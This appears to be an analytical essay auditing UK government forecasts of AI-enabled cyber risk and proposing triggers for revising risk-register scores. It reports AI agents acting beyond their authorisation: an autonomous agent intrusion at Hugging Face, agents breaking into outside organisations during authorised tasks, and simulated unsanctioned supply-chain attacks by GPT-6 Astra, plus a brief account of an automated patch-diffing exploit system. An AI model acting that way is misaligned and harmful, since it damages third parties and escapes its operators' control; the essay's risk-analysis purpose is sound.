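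In the assessment, the government expected political risks to become "as significant as digital risks", but the summary also says that digital risks would have the highest impact to 2025, so it is unclear whether the two were expected to be equal by 2025 or later. There was also no common scale for comparing them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, calls the country's information environment "precarious", which can't be compared with a count of cyberattacks. The register now scores both kinds of threat, but each score covers the whole threat, not AI's share of it. The small number of viral fakes in the 2024 elections suggests that political risks had not caught up by then.

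Open models did stay behind closed ones, at least in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that closed models, which people can use only through the developer, have always led its cyber evaluations. Through most of 2025 the best open models performed like closed ones released 6 to 10 months earlier. By mid-2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months.

This forecast was right, but a risk owner could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For a risk register, how soon open models catch up with today's closed models matters more than whether they are ahead, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. If the gap is seven months or less, most of what closed models can do at the start of a two-year assessment period will be available without safeguards for most of that period.

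The forecast about synthetic media has no probability, and the government did not define "large" or "online content". AI could write half of all new web pages and still account for only 1% of what people read. A testable version would give, say, a 60% chance that by December 2026 AI will have written at least a quarter of the pages in a random sample of new English-language web pages. It would also name the organisation that would draw the sample and the method for identifying AI text.

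All three forecasts that used a probability from the official yardstick were borne out. The other three cannot be scored because they did not use one, which is a good argument for using the yardstick. But three successful forecasts are weak evidence that the assessors used it well. If the true probabilities were in the middle of the stated ranges and the events were independent, all three forecasts would be borne out 58% of the time (0.70 × 0.975 × 0.85). An auditor would need dozens of forecasts to tell whether events that officials call "unlikely" happen about three times in ten.

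### The 2025 forecast about automated attacks

In May 2025 the NCSC made a similar forecast with a later deadline, judging the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027". The forecast period ends in December 2026, or in December 2027 if "to 2027" includes that year.

Several organisations have since reported the event, or something like it. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation it named JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) reported it as a first. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* made a similar claim about another attack in August. Google evidently didn't accept either case,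 or used a stricter definition, since it was still waiting for a first in September.

Google reported a fully automated AI cyberattack in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that the company's researchers called "exploit_agent". The system compares the code of widely used software before and after a security fix, works out what flaw the fix repaired, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw. The November issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

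The intrusion at Hugging Face in July had no human attacker. The company called it "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials before Hugging Face contained it, largely with AI of its own.

| Event | Real target | Nobody directing the attack | Malicious attacker | Advanced |
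|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy test | No | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably |
| JADEPUFFER | Yes | Yes, according to Sysdig | Yes | Unclear |
| exploit_agent | Yes | Yes, according to Google | Yes | Unclear |

No row clearly meets every condition. AISI's test shows that AI can now do most of what the NCSC thought unlikely, but not that an attacker has done it, or that a model could do it against active defenders or with less initial access. The real attacks did involve an attacker and a target, but it is doubtful that they were sophisticated. Working out a flaw from its fix takes skill, but exploit_agent left noisy traces, whereas an advanced attacker would normally try harder to stay hidden. Its known targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

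If Google is right, fully automated attacks have arrived, and the forecast can be defended only by pointing to the word "advanced", which the NCSC didn't define. The NCSC could have avoided this dispute by adding one sentence in 2025 on what would prove the forecast wrong. For example, it might have said that the forecast would fail if its own staff confirmed an attack on a monitored network in which no person gave instructions between the launch and the theft or damage.

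The NCSC may have to mark its forecast wrong, but "unlikely" meant a 25 to 35% chance, which would put an event in the top likelihood band of the risk register. A risk owner who took "unlikely" to mean "can be left out" therefore made a larger mistake than the NCSC did. In an invented example, a cyberattack has a 6% chance of happening without automation and a 15% chance with it. If automation has a 30% chance of arriving, the right estimate is 8.7% (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 15), which is 45% higher than the estimate that ignores automation.

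### Misjudged threats and missing threats

An assessor can misjudge how much AI amplifies a known threat, which officials can correct by changing a number. An assessor can also miss a kind of threat altogether, in which case officials have to write a scenario for it, assign it an owner and often draw up a plan.

The UK has often misjudged these risks. In cyber security, its assessors were mostly too slow to recognise how AI would change the threat. In January 2024 the NCSC expected that research into software flaws would still rely on human expertise in the near term, and that any limited uplift would go to attackers who were already capable. Fifteen months later it named AI-assisted research of this kind as the most significant development to come.

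AISI has had to revise its figures even faster. It measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released that spring then beat the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the two years covered by an assessment of malicious risks, doubling every 8 months gives an 8-fold increase and doubling every 4.7 months gives a 34-fold one. A risk owner who finished an assessment in December 2025 would have used a growth figure that was out of date by March.

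In other fields, estimates were too high rather than too low. Many expected more AI fakes in the 2024 elections than appeared, and virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory. Raising every estimate to account for AI would therefore have improved the cyber entries but made some of the others worse.

The clearest omission is the threat of an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation during an authorised task. This is mostly excusable in the 2023 assessment, which warned of risks from the unpredictability of AI systems and was due before the incidents occurred. It is harder to excuse in the 2026 edition of the register, which the UK government published without such a scenario on 14 July, the same week that Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion.

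Checking old forecasts can't reveal a risk that nobody forecast, so an auditor also has to list the past year's serious incidents and ask which entry would have covered each one. For 2026, the ransomware and the attack on French websites fit the cyberattack entries, but the Hugging Face intrusion fits none of them well. In September AISI reported related behaviour in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

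The record therefore shows that the cyber estimates were too low and that one threat was missing. The omission is more serious, because each cyber estimate had someone responsible for it who could raise it at the next update.

### How revision works now

The Cabinet Office now updates the risks in the classified assessment on a rolling basis instead of waiting for a new edition, and panels of outside experts with an independent chair challenge each updated risk. The Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate, which handles crises, also monitors risks continuously and decides which to prepare for first. A revised score matters only if plans change with it, so the government separately assesses whether its 23 response capabilities could cope with the worst-case scenarios. In 2026 it set up a team to challenge that assessment too.

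The public version changes much less often. The UK government published one edition on 16 January 2025 and the next 18 months later. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI could handle would have grown about 14-fold in that time. The government promises updates only "at appropriate intervals", without setting a date. Businesses and charities are among the register's main intended readers, and those without access to the classified version may be basing their plans on a score that officials have already replaced.

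New scenarios can take even longer to appear. The worldwide IT outage of July 2024 did not lead to an entry for digital resilience failure until July 2026, and another edition was published in between. If an entry for AI agents took as long, it would appear in the summer of 2028.

The government could publish changes to individual entries between editions. Some changes would have to stay secret, and frequent small corrections might confuse local planners. Publishing only new scenarios and changes that move a risk into a different band would limit the number of updates.

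The NCSC renews its forecasts more often, with new ones in May 2025 and in June and November 2026. But a forecast replaced before its deadline may never be checked against events. The NCSC describes its 2025 assessment as building on the 2024 one, but does not say which of the earlier judgements held. A page of old forecasts and their outcomes at the front of each new assessment would take little work and would help risk owners judge how far to trust the rest.

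### What should set off a review

Rolling updates work better if officials agree in advance which events should trigger a review. Otherwise a busy department can treat each new development as slightly too small to act on. After a trigger event, the owners of affected entries should review them within a fixed time, perhaps a month, and record their reasons if they leave the score unchanged. The score shouldn't change automatically, because none of the available triggers measures the likelihood of a register scenario.

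A new test result usually gives the earliest public warning. A simple rule would be to review estimates whenever a model completes a simulated attack that no earlier model could complete. AISI reported such results in April and December 2026, so the rule would not have created too many reviews to handle. The NCSC already responds to tests in this way. After the December result, it said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It would be odd to ask this of companies but not of the departments that own the cyber entries. A test stops giving warnings once models pass it every time, so the rule works only while AISI keeps building harder tests.

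Developers can know even sooner, because they test models before release. A company that declares a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds usually takes on expensive safeguards, so it has little reason to exaggerate but does have a reason to stay silent. Companies also define their thresholds differently, can rewrite them, and sometimes act out of caution, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A declaration is therefore a good reason to open a review, but governments need not wait for one.

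A confirmed incident is the most convincing trigger for revising a risk score, since it involves real defences, but it comes late. If AI doubles the two-year likelihood of an attack from 10% to 20%, an owner who waits for that attack before revising the score will still be waiting after two years in four cases out of five. The trigger therefore has to be a smaller and more common event, such as any confirmed intrusion that no person directed. Counts can also serve as triggers. Otto reports that Google recorded attackers exploiting 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. If the true rate were still 11 and the flaws were independent, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 450 months. One such month should be enough to make an owner ask how much AI contributed, although the count alone doesn't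 show this.

Some counts would give false alarms. After software makers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. A trigger based on the number of exploits in circulation would have gone off even though the added risk was small.

Falling costs are the easiest review trigger to overlook, because no new capability appears. They matter most for criminals and activists, who may be unable to afford many attempts, and least for states. AISI compared the cost of two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold fall is based on advertised prices, and the cheaper model did much worse on a long simulated attack. A tenfold fall in the cost of a capability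 that had already prompted one review would be a reasonable trigger for another.

Owners should also revise an estimate when an open model gains the same capability, because that removes the safeguards and much of the cost. They can plan for this, because if the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, in the first half of 2027 an open model will be able to do what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps, so the date is a reminder to run the test again.
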